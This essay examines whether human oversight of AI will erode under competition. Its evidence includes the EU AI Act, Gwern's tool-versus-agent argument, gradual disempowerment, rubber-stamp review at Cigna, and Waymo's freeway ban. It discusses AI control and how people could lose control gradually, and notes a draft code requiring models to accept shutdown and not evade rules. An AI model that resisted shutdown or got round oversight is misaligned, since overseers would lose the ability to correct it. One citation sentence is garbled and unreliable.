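Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet the game has become more popular. Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025. Fans follow Magnus Carlsen and don't mind that a free engine would beat him easily. Tournament organisers search players for hidden phones to make sure that their moves are their own.

But this audience wants to see unaided people. Correspondence chess allows engines, and its latest world championship final didn't attract enough willing players to fill it. A preference for people therefore does little to sustain systems that combine people and machines, the kind Michelucci and Dickinson proposed. In a service such as medicine, it may not even protect human judgement, because a patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a human doctor may be satisfied with one who reads out the AI's conclusion.

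Preference also protects only the activities people enjoy. Millions could keep watching human chess while AI ran the banks and the army. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but these cultures have little influence within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position.

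### Rules on human control

The European Union has the most detailed general law on human oversight of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Companies that violate these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

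Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in, not that a person approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

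Human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). It appears in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state laws.

Promises about military AI are much vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026), China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither version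 specifies what the human has to do, and the two countries can't easily check each other's compliance.

Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for a person to take part. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or against letting it intercept incoming missiles. He found the cases in between much harder, such as a plane on its way to bomb South Korea.

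Companies also write their own rules. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft that ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and fail at a task if they could only finish it by getting around the rules. A fully autonomous system could meet these conditions, because they require that people be able to stop it but not that they take part in its work. The draft was not yet in use for training, and a company can change its own code of conduct at any time.

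### The erosion argument

Even a rule that people support may not last if it puts those who follow it at a disadvantage. The argument that human steps will erode needs three premises:

1. Operators with fewer human steps are faster or cheaper.
2. The difference is large enough to decide who wins.
3. Rivals can't agree to forgo it.

If all three are true, human steps that don't improve the result will disappear or become a formality, whatever most people would prefer.

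The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replying to the proposal that AI should only give advice, as a map application does, and leave people to act on it. Gwern calls such a system a "tool" and one that acts by itself an "agent". Gwern argues that a slow human step holds up everything else, so replacing the person with an agent can be worthwhile even if the agent is worse in other ways.

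Having few people in the loop can be expensive when something goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software at the high-speed trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since such a firm can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, and without them it is hard to work out what is happening and stop it.

Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can act can run experiments, choose what to learn from and look things up. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, by only answering questions. The claim about learning looked doubtful for a while, because language models gained most of their ability from predicting text people had already written. But developers have since turned those models into agents, as the essay would predict. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may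 slow or even stop the shift to agents in places, "but the pressure will always be there".

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies without it, and countries that rely on people for defence or administration to fall behind countries that don't. This can happen without any AI seizing power, because people hand over each decision for sensible reasons.

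They also explain why the loss would be hard to reverse. Governments currently need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even dictators a selfish reason to educate people and keep them healthy. Some states that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. The same could happen in a state that taxed AI companies instead of workers. Those companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the rules that keep people involved. If the state protected people's incomes, they would become more dependent on a government that had less need of them.

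*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives, and its evidence is mostly historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to question, because large numbers of people who lost their jobs or influence might well interrupt that progress.

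### What resists the pressure

Aviation is a counterexample to the third premise. No airline can undercut its rivals by flying passengers across the Atlantic with one pilot, because regulators require at least two. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show that leaving one pilot alone during the cruise was as safe as having two.

The history of airline crews is less reassuring for people who want to keep humans in the cockpit regardless of performance. Long-distance crews once included a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better equipment took over their work, and in 1981 a US presidential task force found that new jets could fly safely with only two pilots. Regulators resisted competitive pressure to cut a crew position while they thought it made flying safer, then allowed airlines to cut it.

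Medicine may be moving in the same direction. A licensed clinician normally has to approve a prescription, but in January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for chronic conditions by itself. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can issue renewals without their review.

Binding rules work best when the service has to happen where the rule applies. An airline can't avoid European law while landing in Paris, but a company that wants code or a chip design can buy it from a country with no such rule. The most capable thinking systems mainly produce things that can easily be sold across borders, so a national law protects the human steps in those systems less well than it protects pilots.

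Market power can also help human steps survive. A company with no close rival can stay in business with a slow human step, but it could also drop the step and keep the savings, so it needs some other reason to keep people.

Insurers might require a human step by refusing to cover decisions that no person has checked, but they would have little reason to if automation reduced claims. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless-car company Waymo found that, across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. An insurer that believed those figures would charge more to cover a human driver than a Waymo car.

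Customers who demand accountability want someone to answer for mistakes, but that person doesn't have to have checked the work. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling gave Air Canada a reason to make its chatbot more accurate, but not necessarily to have a person read every reply.

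The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the broadest reply. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, and expect people and organisations to stay in control. They think people will spend a growing part of their jobs controlling AI by auditing it, monitoring it and approving its output. They also doubt that caution is always a competitive disadvantage. Waymo, for example, has outlasted less careful driverless-car companies.

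They expect progress to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions one of their examples, a sepsis prediction model from the health software company Epic that performed poorly in real hospitals. Prospect adds the example of the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. This is good evidence against a rapid collapse in jobs, but it doesn't show that the radiologists improve on the AI. The clinic may be doing more scans, and the rules require a doctor to sign the report.

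Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for systems far more capable than people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that they don't apply their account of the division of labour to superintelligent AI because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. But the erosion argument requires only an AI good enough that a customer doesn't miss the human, and such systems already exist for some tasks.

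The case that these human steps will erode is therefore strong in software, trading and research, where work crosses borders and speed matters, and much weaker in a cockpit. It is probably strongest in war, where no higher authority can enforce an agreement to keep them.

### Approval in 1.2 seconds

A company can avoid most of the cost of a rule that requires a human, without breaking the rule or getting it repealed, by keeping the person in the role but removing the work they do.

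In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and passed mismatches to a doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Under state laws, a doctor was generally expected to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds, but 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise medical judgement. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated.

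Many laws leave room for this kind of rubber-stamp approval. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some, such as Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, restrict only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can try to escape them by having someone click a button. Stricter policies require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the person can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and doesn't rely on it too much.

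Green objects even to the stricter policies, for two reasons. First, experiments on automation bias and wrongful overrides suggest that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the system and the company that built it.

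In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime. The court relied on judges to use their discretion and required a written warning about the formula's limits. But judges can't easily tell when to ignore a score if they can't see how it was calculated.

Police use of face recognition shows that human review can fail even when reviewers don't automatically accept the system's output. In trials in London, a system compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and produced 42 matches that researchers could analyse. Officers could reject a match, but they had only a brief look at a face in a crowd. They dismissed 16 matches as not credible and managed to stop 22 of the other 26 people. Of those 22, 14 were the wrong person.

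In a 2019 Detroit police investigation, a face recognition search wrongly linked Robert Williams to a theft from a watch shop. The search report included a warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Detectives showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. Officers arrested him in January 2020, about ten months after the search, and held him for about 30 hours. The human steps added no new information because the contractor was comparing the same two faces as the software. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police need independent evidence before they can put someone identified by the software in a line-up.

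Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show by experiment that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would slow adoption and stop some useful systems, but people would make the important decision while they had time to think about it.

### Taking the driver out

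Driverless cars are a useful test because regulators let companies remove the human driver and then monitored the results. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, first tested its cars in California with safety drivers who could take over. It later obtained permits to operate without them and to carry paying passengers. Remote staff can respond to a car's requests for guidance in confusing situations, but they don't drive it.

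Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own count, its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over 271 million miles. This implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, errors in the data would have to be very large to cancel a threefold difference.

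Both comparisons are with people driving ordinary cars, so they don't show whether a Waymo would be safer still with an attentive safety driver. Without knowing that, we can't say whether the driver is necessary. A safety driver would be expensive and might not stay attentive. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

A human driver would probably have prevented some of Waymo's mistakes on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Five such mistakes in a day would be an unlikely coincidence among human drivers, but Waymo's cars all run similar software, so they can make the same mistake. The company stopped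 freeway rides in May and began resuming them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The problem returned in the autumn. Paoletto (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered a construction closure south of San Francisco, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and no cars collided. It also paused freeway rides in other states, where the order didn't apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

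So the erosion argument held for the driver, whom Waymo removed as soon as it legally could, but not for the regulator. Competition didn't stop California from ordering the cars off the freeway, and officials didn't have to prove that a human would drive better on average. They had also acted before. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, in 2023 Waymo's rival Cruise lost its permits to operate without a driver after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road and, the regulator said, the company held back video of the accident.

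Human control of these cars has moved from the individual journey to decisions about where the fleet may drive. The regulator can refuse permission, and the company has to obey. But the regulator reacts slowly, since Waymo's cars had been entering closed roads for seven months before the ban. Restricting the cars may also lead to deaths. If Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, there will be about three more crashes with injuries for every million miles that passengers travel with a human driver instead. Nobody knows whether it does, because most of the evidence probably comes from city streets.

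### What a real human step costs

A person who must approve an AI's decision needs enough time to examine it, information that doesn't come only from the AI, and the power to refuse without being punished. Article 14 covers the ability to understand and overrule the system, but sets no minimum time. Time often runs out first. Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", as Green says in Hindi (2025), in *Green*, and have many cases to review.

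Reviewing 300,000 insurance claims takes 100 hours of a doctor's time at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a rubber stamp costs five cents a claim and a real review costs $12.50. An insurer that paid for real reviews while its rivals didn't would have to charge more. If a law made all insurers pay for them, none would be at a disadvantage, but their customers would bear the cost.

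Independent information also costs money, because someone has to open the patient's file or look for a witness who saw the theft. Letting reviewers refuse causes delays and some wrongful refusals, and reviewers need protection from a manager who counts how many cases each of them finishes.

A regulator can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether reviewers are really checking an AI's decisions. A reviewer who refuses one case in a thousand may not be paying attention, or the AI may be very good. Airport security tests its screeners with software that inserts false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, and supervisors see how many the screeners catch. A regulator could similarly plant known errors among an AI's decisions and set a minimum share that reviewers have to catch. If one case in 50 were a plant, reviewers would have about 2% more work.

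Planting errors would show whether reviewers were paying attention, but not whether they improved the result, because an AI might catch more of the errors for less money. A society could still pay for the human step so that someone can refuse an order from the system's owner. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and officials have sometimes refused orders, which has limited what governments can do to their own people. For that purpose, the reviewer has to be independent of the owner, and being more accurate than the AI is less important.

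An incoming missile arrives too fast for a person to review the decision to fire, and spending more money can't change that. The people responsible can only decide beforehand when and where the system may fire, and accept that nobody will check individual shots.
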